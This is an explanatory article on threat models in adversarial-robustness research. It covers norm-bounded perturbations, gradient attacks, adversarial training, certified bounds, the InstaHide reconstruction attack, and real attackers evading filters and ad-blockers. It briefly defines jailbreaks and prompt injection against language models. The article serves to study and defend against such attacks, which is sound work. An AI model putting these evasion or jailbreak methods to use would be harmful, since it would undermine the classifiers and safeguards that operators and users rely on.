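# Precise threat models and measurable progress in adversarial robustness

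## Adversarial examples, threat models and norm bounds

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep producing correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Since about 2014, most research on the subject has assumed an attacker who may change an input only slightly, within a limit measured by a mathematical norm. Researchers disagree about whether that assumption served them well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defenses mostly studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this attacker is "highly limited", but defended the assumption because an exact definition gives robustness a value that anyone can in principle compute. Ian Goodfellow,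 one of the first researchers in the area, co-authored both papers. The two camps largely agree that the attacker is unrealistic, but disagree about whether the years spent studying it were a distraction or made it possible to measure progress.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to attack GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs. They shifted the picture's color values up or down by roughly one level out of 256, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled it a gibbon "with high confidence", as OpenAI put it in an introduction to the subject.

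Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by noting that, over short distances, a neural network behaves much like a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε, always in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs, so steps of 1/255 shift the sum by about 590 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. This account may be incomplete, since Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the field has struggled even to understand fully why the weakness exists.

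Early papers used "adversarial example" only for a clean image with small alterations. Goodfellow (2018) dropped that restriction in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Under his definition, a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag also counts if the photographer chose the bag to fool the model.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities under which a defense is supposed to hold.

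The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. For example, a burglar trying to get past a face-recognition lock must be mistaken for someone who is allowed in. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be labeling a malicious program as harmless.

A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. A black-box attacker lacks this information, though papers differ on how many test inputs the attacker may send and how much of the output the attacker sees. Most evaluations of robustness assume a white-box attacker, since a defense that withstands an attacker with full information also withstands one with less. This assumption also means that the defender must commit to a model before the attacker responds. When the attacker moves first, Goodfellow remarks, the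 defender trains on the attacks and usually wins.

Capabilities are what the attacker may do to the input. In the norm-bounded threat model, the attacker receives an input, normally a random image from the test set, and may change it by at most ε, the perturbation budget, measured in an ℓp norm. A complete threat model can be short. For example, the attacker has full knowledge of the network and tries to cause any misclassification without changing any color value by more than 8/255.

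### Norms and budgets

A norm expresses the overall size of a list of changes as a single number. If an attacker changes the pixel values of a three-pixel grayscale image from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 150 and 196, the changes are +3, 0 and −4. Their overall size depends on the norm used.

| Norm | Rule | Size of this change | What a budget limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | count the changed values | 2 | how many pixels the attacker touches |
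| ℓ2 | square the changes, add them, take the root | √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5 | the combined change |
| ℓ∞ | take the largest single change | 4 | the change to any one pixel |

Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same, but researchers call it one. The choice of norm determines which attacks are allowed. An ℓ∞ budget of 4 lets the attacker change all three pixels by 4 at once. An ℓ2 budget of 5 rules that out, but allows a change of 5 to one pixel if the others stay unchanged.

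The most familiar setting is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted it for a public leaderboard of defenses on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images in ten classes. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each value by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Although each change is small, the attacker may change all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so one picture has up to 17^3072 allowed versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

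The same leaderboard has an ℓ2 track with ε = 0.5, on a scale where full brightness is 1. Neither this budget nor the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 contains the other, so a score under one norm can't be used as a score under the other. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 size 1.74, more than three times what the ℓ2 track permits, while an attacker on the ℓ2 track can change a single value by 127/255.

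According to Goodfellow, the budget exists to keep the original labels valid, rather than to keep the change invisible, as many people assume. Paying people to label every altered image would be slow and expensive, but if the change is small enough, the original label still applies and a computer can do the scoring. On this view, the best norm is the one that keeps labels valid over the largest region. Goodfellow compared several norms on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 looking like a 4 but had an ℓ2 size of 4.8, while the ℓ2 distance between one of the 4s and one of the 9s was only 2.83. The ℓ∞ norm correctly ranked the noise as the smaller change, at 0.3, compared with at least 0.76 between any two different digits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial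 Attacks* that a budget can also be too large to make sense, because an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the range can turn every picture into the same flat gray.

### Worst-case loss and robust accuracy

Once the budget is fixed, robustness has an exact value. Write f for the model, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from y. The worst-case loss is

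average over (x, y) of [ maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The term in brackets is the highest loss that any allowed change to a single image can cause. This loss is then averaged over the images.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly under the worst allowed change. An image counts only if f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget. Because δ = 0 is allowed, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average worst-case loss equals one minus the robust accuracy.

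Robustness is hard to verify because the claim covers every allowed version of an input. There are 17^3072 versions, far too many to try them all, and random testing is nearly useless. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. A fast method that always works probably doesn't exist either. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on all such problems exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These networks consist of rectified linear units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit thus has two states, and a naive proof for n units may have to go through 2^n cases.

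Even approximating the smallest change that fools a network is hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured this change by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of units. They also reported that exact verification of a single data point could take a few hours on a network with 300 hidden units and 5 inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values.

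### Upper and lower bounds

Researchers cannot compute robust accuracy, so they bound it from above and below. An attack searches for an allowed change that makes the model misclassify an image. An image is not robust if the attack succeeds, but it may not be robust even if the attack fails, because the search may have missed a harmful change. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certified defense provides a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's output. Images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof are robust, but others may be robust too, because the proof method may be too coarse to show it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound.

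Suppose a model still classifies 60 of 100 test images correctly under an attack, and a certificate proves that 40 of those are robust. The true robust accuracy on the test set is between 40% and 60%, because 40 images have a known failure, 40 have a proof, and 20 are undecided. Better attacks and proofs can narrow this range without any change to the model. If a stronger attack breaks eight of the undecided images, the upper bound falls to 52%. If new proofs cover five others, the lower bound rises to 45%.

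Certificates guarantee a level of robustness, but the guaranteed level is often well below the true one. Weng and colleagues bound each unit's nonlinear response between two straight lines and carry the resulting ranges forward layer by layer to get limits on the final output. On small networks this ran more than 10,000 times faster than exact verification, but the changes it could rule out were two to three times smaller than the true limit. Croce and colleagues judged certificates too loose in general for their leaderboard, so they publish only upper bounds on robust accuracy, which come from attacks. Gilmer and colleagues had already noted the security drawback of such bounds, which is that a weak attack makes a defense look better than it is. When both kinds of bound are available, each can be checked against the other. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers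 and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both for its model, and accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy at every budget, as it must be if the proofs are sound.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

A gradient attack uses the model's derivatives to choose the change. For each color value, the gradient of the loss shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda image, takes a single step, adding ε where the gradient is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings any value outside the budget back within it.

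Measured robustness depends on how thoroughly an attack searches for adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels out of 255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The one-step result therefore overstated the network's worst-case accuracy within that budget by at least ten points.

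Adversarial training means training a model on worst-case altered inputs. For each batch of images, the trainer attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In the notation above, the aim is to find the weights that minimize the worst-case loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on MNIST, mixing clean images with one-step adversarial examples, and the error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or more, so the gain came from the choice of direction. However, this result covered only the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that, with larger budgets, networks trained on one-step examples had no resistance to projected gradient descent, so they trained against that multi-step attack instead.

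Much of the field has since turned to language models and to two other kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user's intent. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers almost always study attacks on language models without a budget, because any text might trigger the forbidden behavior.

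## The case for defining the attacker before measuring a defense

A claim of robustness is hard to test if it places no limits on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues start from the rule that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. They argue that without a threat model, a claim about a defense is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

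Suppose a developer says only that an image classifier is "robust to attack". Taken literally, the claim covers every attacker, including one who flips bits in the stored weights or paints over the picture until it shows something else. No classifier can withstand such attackers, so the claim is false before anyone tests it. If the claim instead covers only the attackers the developer had in mind, the developer can dismiss any successful attack as outside its scope. A threat model prevents both problems by specifying which attackers the claim covers. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model as part of the defense, and they ask for one even when the research is not motivated by security.

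The problem is worse in security than in most fields. As Herley (2016) pointed out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but years without one don't show that it is secure, because an attack may still come. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't establish that the password is safe. Stated goals are easier to work with, because a tester can check whether a system meets them.

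A good evaluation is a serious attempt to break the defense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner told defense researchers that the purpose of an evaluation is to fail to show that the defense is wrong. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) makes the same point using the philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that theories improve when people find counterexamples to them, and Imre Lakatos extended this to mathematical theorems. On this view, security claims should develop the same way.

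### From a stated claim to a comparison

The argument starts with a claim that someone could refute. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a defense that claims 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, when the attacker has white-box knowledge and the ℓ2 size of the change to an image is less than 5. Anyone who pushes accuracy below 90% with changes smaller than 5 has refuted the claim.

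The threat model determines which attacks count. If a defender claims that a defense withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues require an attack paper to stay below 1.5. An attack that instead changes every color value by up to 0.1 is worth publishing, because it suggests that the defense may be of limited practical use, but it does not break the defense. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by 0.1 produces an ℓ2 change of about 5.5, far above the defender's limit.

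This rule protects defenders from criticism over claims they never made, but it doesn't let them choose the attack. The threat model limits which changed inputs are allowed, and the attacker may use any method to find them, including one designed against that particular defense.

Others must also be able to repeat the test. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to release their code and the trained model they evaluated, preferably with a single command that runs the whole defense on an input. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses they studied than evaluating them.

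Researchers can compare the scores of defenses that make claims under the same threat model. A shared threat model also helps them detect some faulty evaluations before anyone finds a better attack. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can do everything an attacker with 8/255 can do, so accuracy should never be higher under the larger budget. Similarly, an attacker who knows the weights can ignore them, so a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one. Gilmer and colleagues call such violations "hardness inversion" and treat them as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete, for example because the attack's search got stuck. These checks only work if both attackers are described exactly enough to tell which is stronger.

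### What a defender may keep secret

A precise threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883. Under it, a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about how it works except a small secret, such as an encryption key. Relying instead on attackers not to discover the method is known as security through obscurity.

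A defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace, so that a leak does only temporary damage, and if an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for every input meet both conditions, provided that the attacker is assumed to know how the defense draws them. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition. Suppose the unprotected model would give three classes the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the defended model returns 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. An attacker who knows both sets of scores can subtract the first from the second to get the secret vector, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and then remove it from every later output.

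Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for testing a defense against an attacker who does not know it exists. Carlini and Wagner had used such an attacker in earlier work, but only to show that some defenses failed even against an opponent that weak, and they later regretted not making this clear.

### Narrow claims and toy problems

Researchers who follow these rules will usually end up with modest claims, which may be hard to publish. After helping to break thirteen more defenses, Carlini wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that reviewers seemed to accept a defense only if it claimed to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. By Carlini's account, reviewers rejected good papers with narrower threat models, and nearly every paper making the sweeping claim was wrong. Researchers also had little reason to attack their own defenses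 thoroughly, since a successful attack would leave them with a negative result nobody would publish. This is one experienced attacker's impression, and Carlini offers no count of reviews to support it, but it shows how vague standards can favor the claims least likely to be true.

Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm-bounded threat model as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow later described it as the "drosophila" of adversarial machine learning, after the fruit fly that geneticists study for convenience. The problem was clear and difficult, which made it good for basic research, but it was not "a current, applied security problem".

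Goodfellow reasoned that studying an adversarial setting requires a formal game, which specifies what the attacker and defender may each do and what each loses under every outcome. These losses need not be opposites, because a defender may want every image classified correctly while a targeted attacker gains only from one particular error. Norm-bounded changes fit this format easily because a computer can score the outcomes.

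Athalye and colleagues described a trade-off between two definitions of an adversarial example. Defining it as any input crafted to fool a neural network is correct but hard to formalize. A definition limited to misclassified inputs within distance ε of a given input is easy to formalize, though incomplete. Carlini and colleagues choose the second because it is exact, and they also expect a model that fails against an attacker limited to distance ε to fail against more realistic attackers.

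### Two reasons for doing the research

Rando and colleagues restated the position for language models in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They distinguish two valid goals for research on attacks and defenses: studying vulnerabilities in real systems and advancing scientific understanding. They want every paper to declare its goal and reviewers to judge it by that goal.

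For work on real systems, they accept problems without an exact definition when the potential harm is clear and immediate. Showing that someone can manipulate a language model into giving harmful answers is useful even if nobody can measure harmfulness precisely. For scientific work, they recommend formal sub-problems that researchers can study rigorously, like the earlier problem of norm-bounded changes to images. They suggest, for example, studying jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length, or make only bounded changes to a sentence.

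The argument for starting small is that a field that can't solve a carefully limited problem has little hope of solving the broader one that contains it. This is plausible when the small problem is part of the large one, but a badly chosen toy problem could be difficult for reasons unrelated to real attacks. Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view that researchers have avoided artificial limits on language-model attackers because they are finally working on real security.

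The division is close to what Gilmer and colleagues, who were critical of norm bounds, had asked for eight years earlier. They urged authors either to adopt a realistic threat model or to give a more specific reason, probably unrelated to security, for studying small changes. Both papers object to work that claims to matter for security but follows the rules of a toy problem. Choosing the scientific route doesn't guarantee insight, however. Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, complained that jailbreaks were turning into "a new ImageNet competition" instead of helping people understand the security of language models.

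### InstaHide

The dispute over InstaHide, a method for hiding private training images, shows that a security claim can be hard to test when a scheme has no formal definition of security. InstaHide concerns privacy rather than adversarial examples, but the difficulty is the same.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, wanted organizations such as hospitals to be able to train a shared model without revealing their patients' scans. The method encodes each image in two steps. It first blends the image with several others, using random weights that add up to 1, and then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values. (The values are rescaled beforehand so that some are negative.) In symbols, the encoding is

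x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₖxₖ)

where x₁ is the private image, x₂ to xₖ are the other images, the λs are the weights, and σ is a random list of +1s and −1s that multiplies the blend pixel by pixel. Every encoding uses new weights, new companion images and a new σ, which together act as a one-time key. The model trains on the encodings, with only a minor loss of accuracy.

For example, suppose a private image has three pixel values, 0.8, −0.4 and 0.2. Blending it with −0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, using weights of 0.6 and 0.4, gives 0.4, −0.2 and 0.4. Flipping the first two signs gives −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An attacker can't tell which signs are original but can still see the size of each blended value. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that random flipping amounts to keeping only the absolute value of each pixel.

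InstaHide's stated goal is to make it "difficult for attackers to recover the training data". This doesn't specify how difficult recovery must be, or how close a reconstruction must come to the original to count as recovery. In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, Carlini (2020) objected that nobody could refute such a claim, because even if an attacker showed that the scheme failed one definition of privacy, it might still satisfy another. Carlini contrasted this with differential privacy, which guarantees that an observer cannot tell whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

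Four months after presenting the method, the team released the *InstaHide Challenge*, a set of 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, 50 for each, from which anyone could try to reconstruct the originals. This gave attackers a definite target, and according to Carlini they broke the challenge within a week. *An Attack on InstaHide* (Carlini, Deng et al., 2020) made the results public on 10 November.

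The full version, Carlini, Deng and colleagues' *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2021), explains the attack. The attacker first takes absolute values, which makes the sign flips irrelevant, then trains a neural network to recognize when two encodings contain the same private image and uses it to sort the encodings into groups. The encodings in a group share a private image but have different companions, so the attacker can recover the private image by solving a system of approximate linear equations. The method produced nearly identical copies of all 100 images. Blending more images into each encoding made the attack stronger.

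A second attack exploited the Challenge's software, which used an ordinary random-number generator. An attacker can work out such a generator's internal state from a few outputs. Knowing this state, the attackers could undo the sign flips. In terms of Kerckhoffs' principle, the key was easy to replace, but attackers could extract it.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues also supplied the definitions that the InstaHide paper lacked. The stricter one is a security game in which the attacker picks two datasets that differ in a single example, receives an encoding of one of them, and must say which one was encoded. They proved that if an encoding can be used to train a model to at least 51% accuracy on nontrivial tasks, some attacker can beat random guessing by a margin of order 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Failing this test would not by itself have broken InstaHide, because the InstaHide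 paper never claimed that the scheme would pass. Reconstruction was more damaging, because preventing it is arguably the weakest form of privacy anyone could expect.

The two sides still disagreed about what the attack had shown. Sanjeev Arora, the senior member of the InstaHide team, replied that the scheme was "never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA", a widely used cipher, and the team said the attack was not yet cost-effective in the intended settings. Carlini answered that the paper had included no such caveat beforehand, and that renting the hardware for the attack cost less than $20. A revised version of the InstaHide paper cites the attack and states that the scheme is not meant to be as strong as RSA and that the paper's security analysis may need revision.

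In December, InstaHide took second place in the Bell Labs Prize. Carlini called the award "a grave error", but later added that the team had told the committee about the attack. *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* (Schultz, 2020) still described InstaHide as a method that may let computers learn from data without compromising privacy.

Carlini was a party to this dispute, although the post also praises the team's code and experiments. The Challenge made the claim testable without a formal definition, so the case doesn't show that one is necessary. But outsiders had nothing definite to test for the four months before that, and the team could then describe the result of the test as a limit of the scheme rather than a failure. If the paper had stated from the start which attackers the scheme was meant to stop and how much effort an attack should take, the same reply would have meant openly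 retreating from a published claim.

### Precise claims about the wrong thing

InstaHide also illustrates an objection to this argument. The paper included a precise result, a proof that finding the blended images is hard for worst-case pixel values. Carlini accepts the theorem but points out that it shows only that some hard-to-decode dataset exists, not that ordinary photographs are hard to decode.

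Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap in the norm-bounded model. They tested the MNIST defense of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 despite many attempts. When they let the attacker change background pixels by any amount while leaving the handwritten digit legible, the defense's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed only six tries to cause an error. These changes exceeded the budget, so the original claim remained true, but an attacker who only needs the digit to stay readable has no reason to stay within it.

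Proponents of precise threat models can accept this result. Carlini and colleagues tell authors to justify any ℓp bound, and to model a realistic attacker when security is the motive. Herley's analysis explains why a precise claim still helps. Once a defender has stated the goals, others can check separately whether the system meets them and whether meeting them keeps people safe. Herley notes that an attacker who succeeds outside the threat model shows that the goals were not enough to keep people safe, even if the system met them. The background-pixel attack did this, and it was informative because everyone knew the defense's stated goals. Gilmer and colleagues also ask for well-defined, clearly stated threat models, with goals drawn from real systems.

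A less obvious drawback of precision is that researchers tend to optimize whatever they can measure. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple idea would solve the toy problem and also work on inputs that are hard to score. Instead, the best results came from training directly on the measure, and the resulting defenses did not hold up outside the norm bound. Gilmer and colleagues concluded from the many papers using the ℓp measure that quantifiable rules make follow-up research easier, but that someone must also define where those rules apply. In 2018, Goodfellow recommended devising formal attack models beyond norm bounds and studying messy real problems alongside the clean ones.

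## The case that norm bounds describe no real attacker

Critics of the norm-bounded threat model accept that it is precise, but object that it doesn't describe any real attacker. The attacker it describes is given a random input, can change it only slightly, and succeeds only if the target model gets that particular input wrong. People who try to get past spam filters, malware detectors and copyright checks usually choose their own input, and they rarely care whether their changes are noticeable.

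### What attackers may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit, and looked for a real product or service to match each type.

| Type of input | Starting point | Restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | an input the attacker is handed | no person can detect the change | none found |
| Content-preserving change | an input the attacker is handed | the content must survive | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
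| Non-suspicious input | the attacker's choice | it must seem real to a person | getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | the attacker's choice | it must carry a certain payload | email spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | the attacker's choice | none | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The norm-bounded model comes closest to the top row. Gilmer and colleagues found cases where a less noticeable change would help the attacker, for instance by delaying detection, but none where the attacker had to be undetectable. An attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from another input. In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight.

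Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but where black meets white it changes a pixel by the full 255 levels, compared with a usual budget of 8. Two pictures can also be at the same ℓ2 distance from an original when one looks nearly identical to it and the other looks plainly damaged. Raising the budget doesn't help, because it allows obvious changes as well as subtle ones.

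Papers on defenses often use the example of an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it as motivation. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light, from any angle and against any model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists invisible changes but recognizes fewer ordinary signs might not make the car any safer.

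Malware authors write the whole file and can change the code in any way that keeps it working. Sophisticated ones already produce viruses that encrypt their payload and vary the routine that decrypts it. Yet two of the defense papers that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed assumed an attacker who makes only a few changes, counted by the ℓ0 norm, to the features that the detector extracts. Malware authors have no reason to respect that limit. In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini likewise told researchers that ℓp changes don't matter for malware.

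Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches and do not claim to understand each system fully. They ask only that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security be able to name at least one system that the rules fit.

### The test-set attack

An attacker who receives a random input may not need to change it at all. The attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack. None of the defenses they surveyed stops this, because they all make some errors on ordinary data.

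If a model errs on a share e of ordinary inputs, the attacker needs 1/e tries on average to find an error. That is 20 tries for an undefended classifier with 95% accuracy, but only about eight for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which is 87.3% accurate on clean images. The defense therefore makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues list eleven defense papers whose methods raised the error rate on ordinary test data.

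Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a separate passage, arguing that the share of inputs that cause errors is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, but most undefended models are very likely to fail on the ones it produces.

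Goodfellow proposed choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this trade-off into a formula. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Suppose that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two error rates are then

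ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust model: 1 − A + z

The two models are equally accurate overall when z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm. If the attack does ten times as much harm, then by the same reasoning the robust model can give up 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that in lending, for example, the two harms may differ by orders of magnitude. But their formula also overstates the robust model's advantage, because real robust models still fail under many attacks. The network of Mądry and colleagues was 45.8% accurate under a twenty-step attack. It makes fewer errors than an undefended network that gets 95%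 of clean images right and no attacked ones only if attacks are more than about 14% of all inputs. The formula also leaves out the computation needed for robust training, which can be 100 to 1,000 times as much as for ordinary training.

### Leaving the digit and changing the rest

Gilmer and colleagues cut the accuracy of the MNIST defense to 0% by altering only background pixels. They were imitating an attacker who only has to preserve the content of an image, such as someone trying to post an embarrassing picture of another person on social media without triggering an automatic filter. The other person must remain recognizable, but the rest of the picture can change.

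To keep the digit clear, they protected every pixel brighter than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, along with every pixel within two steps of those, and let the attacker set the rest freely. A larger budget would not have helped the defense, because the altered images were so far from the originals under every ℓp norm that a budget large enough to include them would also have included real images of other digits. No model can be expected to give all of those images the same label, so better norm-bounded defenses are unlikely to stop this attack.

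The random-line attack took even less skill. It needed a median of six tries and no access to the model's weights, architecture or training data. Gilmer and colleagues argue that defenders should first deal with crude attacks like this one, because a defense that fails against random changes will also fail against an expert who is allowed to make the same kinds of change.

### What real attackers do

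Studies of real attacks mostly support the critics. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) searched about four million images from two Chinese social media sites and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements that had evaded at least one automatic filter. The advertisers had added noise or texture, blurred the images, or turned them gray to defeat detectors that rely on skin color. People could easily see these alterations, yet 35.6% of the images got past all four detectors the team tried, including Google's and Baidu's.

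In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's image-based detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that looked like attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23, used cropping on 20 and left the name out on 16.

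Apruzzese and colleagues found that these methods were effective, took little effort and were unlikely to involve gradients, but they could not be certain because only the attackers could confirm how they had made the pages. The sample also excludes pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless, which could include pages from fully successful gradient attacks. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

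A classifier is also rarely an attacker's only obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook puts three other layers in front of its content classifiers, to catch automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behavior. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, so they learn little about how to fool the classifier.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that people cite as real-world attacks on machine learning. They concluded that robust models help most after a breach has exposed the model or its data, or when the model runs on customers' machines, where attackers can take it apart. The anti-virus product Cylance met the second condition. Outsiders worked out which pieces of text its list of trusted programs relied on and pasted them into malware, which the product accepted. In most of the other cases, Raff and colleagues preferred cheaper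 measures such as human checks or stricter registration. They acknowledge that they used their own judgment to estimate how likely each kind of attack is, so the review is better at showing alternatives to robust models than at measuring risk.

Defenders of gradient-based testing can partly answer this objection, since an attacker may find the same errors without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, and treats this strategy as otherwise the same as its own gradient attack. On that view, gradients quickly reveal weaknesses that a patient attacker would find slowly. This is a good reason to use gradients in testing, but it doesn't justify the norm bound, because a search confined to changes of 8/255 excludes attacks such as cropping a logo.

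In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about the six attacks that researchers study most. They found that all the threat models applied to how these practitioners used AI, but that researchers often assumed attackers had more information than they usually have in practice.

At least one real attacker is also a good candidate for being norm-bounded. Gilmer and colleagues had allowed that such an attacker might be found, and four months later *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) proposed advertising networks that want to defeat visual ad-blockers. These programs analyze a web page as it appears to the user and hide anything that resembles an advertisement. The network has to show a particular customer's advertisement, so it can't keep trying different ones until the blocker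 misses one. It can download the blocker and study it offline, which gives it white-box access. It also wants users to notice nothing unusual.

Tramèr and colleagues fooled seven visual detectors with success rates of 100% by making barely visible changes to advertisements, logos and other page content. They could also make a blocker hide an innocent user's post by placing an altered image next to it. In a talk, Carlini checked several lines of research for new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model, and found all three in the work on ad blocking.

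This is a serious but narrow counterexample to the claim that no real attacker fits the model. Tramèr and colleagues showed what an advertising network could do, but did not report that any had done it. They built two of their seven detectors themselves to imitate a commercial project. An advertising network could probably also tolerate a faint visible pattern, so even here the limit on the change is looser than a fixed ε.

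### Did competitions steer the field?

Critics also argue that competitions made the problem worse by rewarding norm-bounded attacks and defenses, so that researchers pursued high scores instead of studying real attackers. The main example is a contest that Google Brain organized for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference.

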